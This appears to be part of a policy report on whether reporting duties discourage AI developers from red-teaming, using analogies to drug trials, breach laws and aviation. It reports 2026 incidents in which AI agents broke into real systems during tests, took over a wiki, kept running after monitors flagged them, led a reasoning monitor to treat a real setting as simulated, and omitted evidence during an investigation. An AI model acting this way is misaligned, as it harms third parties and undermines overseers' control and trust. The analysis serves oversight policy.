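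The case also affected other companies. EPA tightened its penalty policy on missing export notices, which companies must file when they ship certain chemicals abroad. The chemical industry's trade association then asked for a coordinated effort with EPA, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations of the export rule. These violations were failures to send notices, so they are not evidence about toxicity testing, but they do show how many violations can go unreported until companies face a credible threat and have a reason to come forward.

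### Drug trials

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a clinical trial confirmed earlier signs that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The case led to demands that companies publish the results of all their trials. Cahoy (2007), in *Medical Product Information Incentives and the Transparency Paradox*, warned that such rules could leave patients with less information, because companies might run fewer voluntary trials if every bad result became public and could be used in lawsuits.

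The argument applies only to some trials. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without trials showing that it is safe and effective, and regulators often ask for more trials as a condition of approval. Companies have the most discretion over further studies of drugs already on the market, which are also the studies most likely to reveal a rare side effect. Cahoy suggested limiting companies' liability when they disclose promptly, by adapting a rule that restricts the use of a defendant's later repairs as evidence against it. The article predicts what an economically rational company would do and does not measure what companies actually did.

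Dahm, González and Porteiro put a similar argument into a formal model in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009). They found that a compulsory registry of every trial, combined with a database where companies can choose to post results, could achieve full transparency. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can keep quiet about a bad result because customers don't know whether it tested at all. With a registry, everyone can see that a trial took place, so a missing result looks like bad news, and a company with a mediocre result does better to post it than to let people assume something worse. The three researchers' later work on enforcement also found that stricter checks can reduce testing.

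In the model, full transparency deters some trials by reducing what companies gain from them. As an invented example, suppose a trial of a drug already on the market costs $3 million. A good result would add $10 million in profit, and a bad one would reduce profit by $12 million if it became public. A company that can hide bad results runs the trial if the chance of a good one is above 30%, since 0.3 × $10 million covers the cost. A company that must publish needs a chance of about 68%. The publication rule therefore deters trials with a chance between 30% and 68%. These trials have the least predictable outcomes, and doctors would learn the most from them.

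Drug companies that must disclose trial results still have a strong reason to run trials, because a good result helps sell the drug. Red-teaming does less to increase sales. If disclosure deters some drug trials, a comparable duty could therefore deter a larger share of red-teaming, unless the value of fixing weaknesses makes up the difference.

Evidence on whether the number of trials fell is much thinner. Registering trials in advance and posting their results are now the two most widely required forms of trial transparency, according to Dal-Ré (2024), so the effect has had plenty of opportunity to appear. But registries are also the main way of counting trials. When registration becomes compulsory, previously unrecorded trials enter the count, which could hide a real decline. Compliance is another problem. Cochrane's *Clinical Trial Transparency* urges governments to enforce existing reporting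 rules. A rule that companies can ignore should not deter many trials, so a steady number of trials would not show what full enforcement would do.

Mayor's 2015 news report in the *BMJ* described an analysis that linked transparency rules to a large fall in positive trial results. That finding doesn't show whether fewer trials were run. The fall could mean that researchers could no longer wait to see the data before choosing which outcome to emphasize, which would be a benefit of disclosure. Until someone separates the effect of the rules from the growth of the registries, the claim that disclosure reduces the number of trials rests on Dahm and colleagues' model and on arguments like Cahoy's.

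### Security breaches

Breach notification laws require a company to tell customers, an authority or both when somebody gains improper access to certain data. The company may not notice a breach for months, because an intruder can copy files while everything keeps working.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015; *Journal of Cybersecurity* version, 2016) models what makes companies comply with a breach-reporting law. Two identical companies decide how much to spend on security, and a breach at one makes a breach at the other more likely. Each company detects only some of its own breaches (80% in the worked figures) and decides whether to report those to the authority, which uses the reports to help the other company protect itself.

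Reporting costs the company an amount *q*, from paperwork and possible bad publicity. If the company stays silent, the authority audits it with probability *a*. An audit always finds the breach, and the company then pays *q* plus a sanction *S*. Silence has an expected cost of *a* × (*q* + *S*), and the company reports only if that is at least *q*, which requires an audit rate of at least *q* / (*q* + *S*).

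If reporting costs a company anything, no sanction is large enough to make it report without audits. If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, the authority must audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculated that it would need more than 40,000 audits. A sanction nine times the cost of reporting would lower the rate to 10%, or 8,000 audits.

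Higher sanctions cause another problem, because an audit reveals a breach but not whether the company knew about it. A company that missed a breach therefore pays the same penalty as one that concealed it. At the lowest audit rate that makes companies report, a company that missed its breach pays *q* on average, the same as one that reported. If the authority raises the sanction and cuts the number of audits, this average stays the same, but a few unlucky companies pay very large penalties. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to set sanctions at a level where the law benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the authority's advice helps.

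Penalizing companies for breaches they missed also gives them a reason to look harder. The basic model leaves this out because it treats a company's ability to detect breaches as fixed. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), lets companies divide their spending between detecting breaches and preventing them. In that model, a duty to report leads companies to spend more on detection and less on prevention than is best for society, although some enforcement practices can shift their priorities back toward prevention.

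This is the opposite of what the discouragement argument predicts. A likely reason is that a company in this kind of model is penalized for an unreported breach even if it didn't know about it, whereas under the NRC's enforcement policy not knowing is usually a protection. An AI law that penalized any serious weakness an auditor found would give developers the same reason to search, but it would also punish a developer that searched competently and missed something.

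Such a law also needs good auditors. Suppose an audit finds only half of the unreported weaknesses and the sanction equals the cost of reporting. The authority would then have to audit every company to make reporting worthwhile. If audits found fewer, it would also have to raise the sanction. An auditor may almost always detect that a misuse filter isn't running, but nobody could expect to find every jailbreak.

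*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) tests how the wording of breach laws affects reporting. US states word their laws differently, so the paper compares the number of breaches that became public in each state in 2014 and 2015, adjusted for the number of organizations in each sector. Its main data set has 1,502 breaches.

| Provision in the state's law | Difference in publicly reported breaches |
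|---|---|
| The attorney general receives breach notices and publishes them | 43% more |
| Companies must also notify credit agencies | 34% more |
| Companies need not notify anyone if they judge harm to customers unlikely | 21% fewer |
| The law caps the penalty for failing to notify | No significant difference |
| Customers can sue over a failure to notify | No significant difference |

The researchers estimate that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, rather than the actual 781, if every state had adopted the first two provisions and dropped the exemption for unlikely harm. The estimate assumes that breaches are equally common in every state after accounting for sector. It also uses records that place each breach at the company's headquarters, which may be in a different state from the customers.

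The exemption is the closest parallel to a reporting threshold that AI developers apply to their own findings. Companies that used it had already found a breach and then decided they did not have to report it. Some were no doubt right that nobody would be harmed. Because the result measures what companies do after a discovery, it supports the concern that developers will redefine their findings more than the concern that they will avoid looking for weaknesses.

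Evidence about how hard organizations look for breaches is indirect. Relative to its size, the retail and general business sector reported the fewest breaches. Financial companies reported about four times as many, medical organizations nine times and schools and universities twelve times. In four states that publish breach notices, hacking accounted for 133 of the retail and general business sector's breaches, compared with 107 if causes had been spread evenly across sectors. Accidental disclosures, such as an email sent to the wrong person, accounted for 29 instead of 51. Shops and other businesses presumably also send emails to the wrong people, so Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many of their breaches go undetected or unreported. Attackers' preferences could explain part of the pattern, but not the low number of accidents.

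There is better evidence that reporting harms the company that does it. Among the stock market studies that Bisogni and colleagues review, one found that companies lost 2.1% of their market value within two days of disclosing a breach, another found a 0.6% fall on the day of disclosure, and a third found no significant effect. Confidential reporting seems to meet less resistance. In the first quarter of 2017, companies in the Netherlands reported 2,300 breaches to the national authority, which did not publish them, compared with an estimated 1,264 for the whole United States in a year. Differences between Dutch and American rules may explain some of the gap. Bisogni and colleagues regard the extra reports as a burden with no clear security benefit.

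### What a low number of reports can mean

The best-supported premise of the discouragement argument is that reporting has a cost and companies respond to it. Stock prices fall after some disclosures, companies use exemptions when the law provides them, and chemical companies complained about penalties until EPA set a limit. The premise that the duty to report begins when a company learns of a problem holds for section 8(e), but not for a breach law that penalizes companies for not knowing. The premise that companies decide privately how hard to look for problems fits most chemical testing and the voluntary part of drug testing.

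No measurement in these cases establishes the final premise, that companies gave up worthwhile searches because they would have had to report the results. Dahm and colleagues' model predicts that companies would do this, while Laube and Böhme's companion model predicts more detection. Researchers and regulators have caught companies withholding findings, as the studies of Sarbanes-Oxley also suggested. They may have caught this rather than canceled tests partly because a withheld finding leaves more evidence.

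The same difficulty affects any regulator that tries to judge companies by how many reports they send. That number is the number of weaknesses a company has, multiplied by the share it finds and the share of those it reports, so companies that differ on these factors can still send the same number of reports.

| Developer | Weaknesses | Share found | Share of findings reported | Reports | Weaknesses never found |
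|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 80% | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Silent | 50 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 10 |
| Not looking | 40 | 10% | 100% | 4 | 36 |

The regulator receives four reports from each of the three developers. If it inspects their records, it can identify the developer that withheld findings, whose files contain 40. The other two each have four findings on file, matching their reports, so the regulator needs independent tests of their safeguards to tell them apart. A team that finds 80% of the weaknesses would turn up about 29 new ones at the developer that did not look, and at most one at the safe developer.

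A regulator that tested the systems without reading the records would find many unreported weaknesses both at the developer that stayed silent and at the developer that did not look, and it could not tell which company had known about them. The auditors in Laube and Böhme's model face this problem. A regulator needs access to both the records and the systems if it wants to punish concealment without punishing ignorance.

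Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If reports fall after a new law takes effect, safeguards may have improved, lawyers may have become more cautious, or the company may have cut its red team. A rise can be misleading too. States whose attorneys general published breach notices had 43% more known breaches, which the researchers attribute to more breaches becoming public rather than more occurring.

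The details of reports can be useful even when the total number is not. Bisogni and colleagues noticed that accidents were missing from the retail figures by comparing the causes of breaches across sectors. A regulator could similarly compare AI developers by asking how each weakness was discovered, as the nuclear regulator already does for equipment failures. If nearly all of a developer's reports began with customer complaints or tips from outside researchers, its red team would probably not be finding much.

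## AI developers' reasons to search, and who would notice if they stopped

The argument that a reporting duty discourages searching depends on two assumptions, that developers choose how hard to look and that outsiders cannot see this choice. Both were partly true of AI developers in 2026. No US state law set a minimum amount of red-teaming, but companies had other reasons to search, and outsiders exposed several failures that the companies had missed or not announced.

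### Reasons to search without a reporting duty

A company has a commercial reason to test its safeguards when a release depends on them. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from its tests that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and it offered Mythos 5 only to invited users. It sold the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 once broader misuse filters were ready, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

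Weaknesses can also hurt the company's customers, which can in turn hurt the company. Anthropic plans to keep data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, even though some customers want it to keep none. It says it caught several attacks on customers' systems only by comparing many requests over time.

Published safety frameworks also give developers a reason to search for weaknesses. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's framework includes a plan to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The state laws require large developers to follow their frameworks, but developers write the frameworks themselves and can change them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticized Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down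 or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change gave the company necessary flexibility.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Calvin, in which he counts Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological misuse among the steps that were commercially costly. Customers watch these matters too, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote alerts about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents for organizations that use AI agents.

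In the invented example, all these reasons are part of the $5 million that finding a weakness is worth to the developer. They are strongest when a weakness threatens sales or customers, and weaker when it would harm strangers.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Even the biological safeguards that Amodei cites failed silently on one channel for eleven months, much like the filter in the invented cloud example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had about 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests.

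Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message that people sent through the platforms in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

So red-teamers had been sending dangerous requests through an unfiltered channel, and the gap still lasted eleven months. They may have been testing the model's own refusals, in which case the missing filter would not have seemed strange to them. A company can do a lot of red-teaming without testing a particular safeguard.

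No category in the state laws clearly covers this failure, since nobody is known to have suffered harm. Anthropic published it anyway in August, and said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed. It also corrected its February estimate of the risk from biological and chemical weapons, from very low to low.

Anthropic's other main disclosure came from rereading old records. On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same organization, so there were three incidents, the earliest in April. The models had been told to hack a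 fictional target, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Anthropic found the incidents quickly once it decided to look, but the evidence from April had gone unrecognized for about three months.

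The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to study. The set contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. The model found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

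Rare failures like these are easy to miss with light checking. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved a break-in, so a reviewer who checked a random one in 500 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward.

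OpenAI's disclosure therefore led another company to search, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to search too. The invented example leaves out this benefit because other companies and the public receive it, rather than the developer that pays for the campaign.

### OpenAI's disclosures and the companies that published none

OpenAI published more incidents as the year went on, and by October 16 it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that the company found some of the cases itself while reviewing the Hugging Face break-in. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and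 a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

Outsiders exposed other incidents. In September, researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks and stayed quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had not announced the incident because it resembled cases the company had already shared, and that it was time to set standards for when and how to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that agents had reached twelve more websites. A public log at Vanderbilt University contained some of the traces.

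OpenAI therefore searched, found problems and did not announce all of them promptly. The list could be growing because of better monitoring, pressure from outside researchers or a new disclosure policy, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, and three came from OpenAI. None came from Google or Meta, although both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot assessment that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Participating companies shared two more incidents anonymously. The public list therefore mostly shows which companies write detailed reports.

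Rein also links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures.

The companies did most of this searching when no US law required them to report what they found. These records therefore show that developers will search without a reporting duty, but not whether a duty would make them search less.

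The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Its Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the gravest. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when. Regulators may have learned something the public didn't know if OpenAI sent the report before the researchers published, but the requirement added little if the report came afterward.

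### Scrutiny of companies that disclose

The companies that disclosed most also attracted a great deal of criticism. CTech reports that the July disclosures increased calls for mandatory safety testing and tighter regulation. The Next Web put the 133 million unfiltered exchanges in its headline, using figures Anthropic had published itself, and no rival faced a similar headline about its own filters. A manager at another company could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to disclose weaknesses, or not to look for them.

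But staying silent did not always protect a company. OpenAI had to explain both the takeover of the German wiki and its decision not to announce it. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and another member of Congress asked OpenAI about similar cases and the company refused to answer. Candor also brought some goodwill. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, called it "excellent" that the company shared its safety failures.

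If every developer had to report the same kinds of findings, and the rule worked, a company that reported a weakness would no longer look worse than a rival that had found the same weakness and hidden it. It would still look worse than a rival that had never searched. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce this disadvantage, since newspapers could not compare them.

### What outsiders can see

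An outsider might notice a particular failure, or that a company has stopped looking for failures. A break-in at another company leaves evidence outside the developer. A filter that has stopped working usually does not, and a cut to the red-team budget almost never does.

| Who might notice | A break-in at another company | A dead filter on one channel | Less red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they can search the logs | Yes, if they test the channel | Yes, if they can see plans, staffing and test records |
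| Government testers | Mainly in their own tests | Only if they test that channel | Not directly |
| Employees and contractors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Victims | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Independent researchers | If agents leave public traces | If they can use the channel | No |

Victims do not reliably notice intrusions. Hugging Face noticed the one into its systems, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed theirs. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic still learned of the episode only from its own review.

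Companies can receive tips from outside. In April 2026, one led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The access had lasted several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Government testers can find what a developer missed. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking test 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten of the runs, the models took unsanctioned actions against real targets. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's own methods were. Outsiders can learn something about the quality of a developer's red team from such results, but the institute can test only the models and channels it has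 access to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a company have the best chance of seeing how hard it searches for safeguard weaknesses. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. The company also gave them work computers and office space, and it cannot veto their publications. With that access, METR could compare Anthropic's red-team projects from one quarter to the next.

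Anthropic can still redact confidential information. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgment.

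An earlier METR review shows how much outside scrutiny depends on access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

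The public version already discloses gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents inside the company, and automated reviewers read only a small fraction of some kinds of traffic. In one case, agents working for an employee whose AI use was not logged deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, and it had no record to confirm its belief that the deletion was an honest mistake. In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

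Critics doubt that METR can act as a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Anthropic announced the new terms a month later, and they answer the complaint about vetoes but not the one about withdrawal. A developer that planned to cut its testing could first end the arrangement, although that would be a conspicuous warning to outsiders.

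OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

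Apollo's part of the pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo soon used that right, saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

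Outside investigators also depend on the records a company hands over. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the team studying the Hugging Face attack reached some of its major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The AI agents that helped with the analysis had repeatedly omitted evidence and made errors.

### Outside detection in the invented example

Even unreliable outside detection changes the developer's calculation. In the invented example, the developer cancels its $0.4 million campaign because the cost of reporting cuts the expected benefit to 0.2 × (5 − 4) = $0.2 million.

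Now suppose someone else would expose a weakness the developer had missed 30% of the time, and exposure would cost the developer $10 million in lawsuits, lost contracts and emergency work, on top of the losses already counted in the $5 million. Finding and fixing the weakness first avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = $3 million. The expected benefit rises to 0.2 × (5 − 4 + 3) = $0.8 million, twice the cost of the campaign, so the developer runs it.

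With these figures, the campaign is worth running if the chance of exposure is above 10%. A chance that high may be realistic for agents that break into other companies, but it is less realistic for a filter that is off on a platform only contractors use. If the chance were 2%, the expected benefit would be 0.2 × (1 + 0.2) = $0.24 million, and the developer would still cancel the campaign.

Outside detection adds less incentive to run searches that are unlikely to succeed. A campaign with a 5% chance of success would be worth running only if the chance of exposure were above 70%, because at 70% its expected benefit is 0.05 × ($1 million + 0.7 × $10 million) = $0.4 million, which is the break-even point. Outside detection therefore gives developers the most reason to search for weaknesses that leave public traces, and the least reason to search for silent failures that take a long, uncertain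 search to find.

### Requiring a minimum amount of testing

A legislature could instead require some tests and let inspectors read the records, as the nuclear rules do. A developer then could not quietly cancel those tests to avoid having to report a weakness.

The 2026 failures suggest two requirements. A nuclear-style daily check of every route to a model, including platforms for contractors, would have caught the eleven-month gap almost immediately. A check that a test machine has no internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, which all involved machines that staff wrongly believed were offline. Both checks take few resources and have a clear pass or fail.

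Anthropic now asks outside partners to follow similar rules when they test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, partners should run each test in an isolated environment without internet access and verify the setup beforehand. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run continuously. These are one company's conditions for its partners, but a regulator could turn most of them into a checklist.

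Rules that require a minimum amount of testing do little to help the search for new jailbreaks, because a company could meet the minimum with weak tests. It could hire inexperienced testers for the required hours, or spend those hours on attacks that its filters already block. The regulator would then receive complete records that contain few findings.

Even companies that want to find problems run tests that miss them. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the models showed in these incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. The new monitors it tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. In a separate search for flawed training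 tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company that wanted a clean result could make the same mistakes on purpose.

Outsiders could judge developers' tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. A regulator could require such reviews. It could also have someone plant known faults, such as a disabled filter on a test account, and count how many the red team finds.

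Another way to detect a weaker search is to compare the red team's findings with those of independent testers. Suppose a developer's red team finds 30 jailbreaks in a model, an independent team finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The red team therefore found 60% of the independent team's jailbreaks. If that rate holds for all the model's jailbreaks, there are about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), of which the two teams have found 38. A red team that had only repeated old attacks would share few findings with a skilled independent team, so its estimated rate would fall.

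The estimate assumes that the two teams search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate overstates the red team's performance and understates the number of undiscovered jailbreaks. A requirement based on the estimate would still be much harder to satisfy than a required number of testing hours.

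## Safe harbors and aggregate reporting

Rules that require certain tests do little to encourage the search for attacks nobody has tried yet, so developers still weigh for themselves whether to do that search. Two proposals are meant to change that decision by making reports less harmful to the company that files them. A safe harbor is a rule, known in advance, that protects a company that reports from specified consequences if it meets stated conditions. Aggregate reporting lets a developer report its findings periodically as counts or summaries instead of one by one.

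In the invented example, the developer cancels a $0.4 million campaign with a 20% chance of success because reporting a finding costs it $4 million. Suppose a safe harbor cuts that cost to $1 million. A finding is then worth a net $4 million, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 4 = $0.8 million, and the developer runs the campaign. The campaign is now worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%, compared with 40% without the safe harbor and 8% with no reporting duty.

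Unlike a nuclear-style reporting threshold, a safe harbor can also help searches in which almost any finding would be serious enough to report.

### The parts of a safe harbor

Safe harbors differ in whom they protect, from which consequences, on what conditions and with what exclusions.

Each consequence of reporting needs its own kind of protection. A regulator can promise not to fine a company that reports, but stopping private lawsuits or keeping a report out of court normally takes a statute. Neither measure prevents bad publicity, which depends on whether the report stays confidential.

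Suppose the $4 million in the example consists of $1.5 million in legal work, $1.5 million in bad publicity and $1 million in delay. Legal protection alone cuts the cost to $2.5 million. The original campaign is then worthwhile, since its expected benefit is 0.2 × 2.5 = $0.5 million, but a campaign with a 15% chance of success is not, since its expected benefit is about $0.38 million. If the report is also confidential, the cost falls to $1 million and the second campaign becomes worthwhile too.

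Waiving fines for a reported incident would do little under the state AI laws, because they do not fine developers for the incident itself. Developers have more to fear from officials or plaintiffs using a report as evidence, for instance that the developer broke its own safety framework. A safe harbor for AI would therefore have to limit how others can use the report.

Safe harbors usually require reporting by a deadline and fixing the problem. They usually exclude deliberate violations, repeated violations and events that caused serious harm. A safe harbor is worth less to a developer that can't tell beforehand whether a finding will qualify. With a 60% chance of qualifying, a promised cut in the developer's cost from $4 million to $1 million lowers the expected cost only to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = $2.2 million.

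### Protection for outside researchers

In AI policy, "safe harbor" often means protection for outsiders who test a company's models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) called on AI companies to protect independent researchers who test released systems. The companies' terms of service prohibit much of this testing, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

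Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for outsiders who find flaws. Under the technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. To avoid protecting attackers, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account, or it could explain suspensions and let researchers appeal. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms through the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

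Outside researchers mainly need protection from the developer, which can grant it without a new law. A developer that reports a weakness in its own safeguards needs protection from regulators, plaintiffs and the press, and a promise to outside researchers doesn't make that report any less risky.

Protecting outside researchers could still make a developer search harder, because it raises the chance that somebody else will expose a weakness. In the version of the invented example with outside detection, exposure cost the developer an extra $10 million. If protection raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, the campaign's expected benefit would rise from 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = $0.3 million to 0.2 × (1 + 1.5) = $0.5 million, and the developer would run it.

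Longpre and colleagues also think researchers avoid risky searches for much the same reason that critics of mandatory reporting expect companies to. Researchers who are unsure how a company will react may study harmless-looking attacks instead of dangerous ones. This view is based on informal discussion among the paper's coauthors and their colleagues, not on measurement.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

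The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report safety problems, including their own mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes using it after briefly clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and the pilot mistook an instruction to stay out for permission to enter.

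The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the flying rules, but reports go to the space agency, NASA. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), they pass through these steps:

1. The pilot fills in a form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
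3. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, keeping no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It passes urgent safety information to the FAA after doing this, and publishes periodic findings.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets several conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

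The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware or should have become aware of it. In an AI law, the "should have become aware" clause would cause the same problem as any should-have-known rule, because a developer that found an old jailbreak might already have lost its protection.

The FAA gave the work to NASA because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. It says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. NASA staffs the system with active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, who can judge what a report means. Under the California and Illinois AI laws, by contrast, reports can reach the officials who enforce them.

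Despite the system's age, it is hard to say how well it works. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes GAO's finding that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating its effectiveness. The pilot who strayed into the airspace also didn't have to search for the mistake, so the system is a better model for encouraging people to share what they know than for encouraging them to look for problems.

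Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI. The United States has many pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about a biological misuse filter on a contractor platform might identify the company even without naming it. But the aviation rules also let organizations send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, and AI developers could similarly send red-team log entries to an independent body.

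### Rules for environmental audits

The environmental self-audit, in which a company checks its own plants for violations, is a closer parallel to red-teaming. These audits can take a great deal of work. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for leaks. In the 1990s, regulators fined several companies that had reported emissions they discovered themselves, and companies then demanded protection.

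EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. EPA's fines have two components. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter for its chimney. The other, the gravity component, is punishment. EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company:

- finds the violation through a systematic audit program;
- discloses it within 21 days of discovery, before the government or a plaintiff prompts it to;
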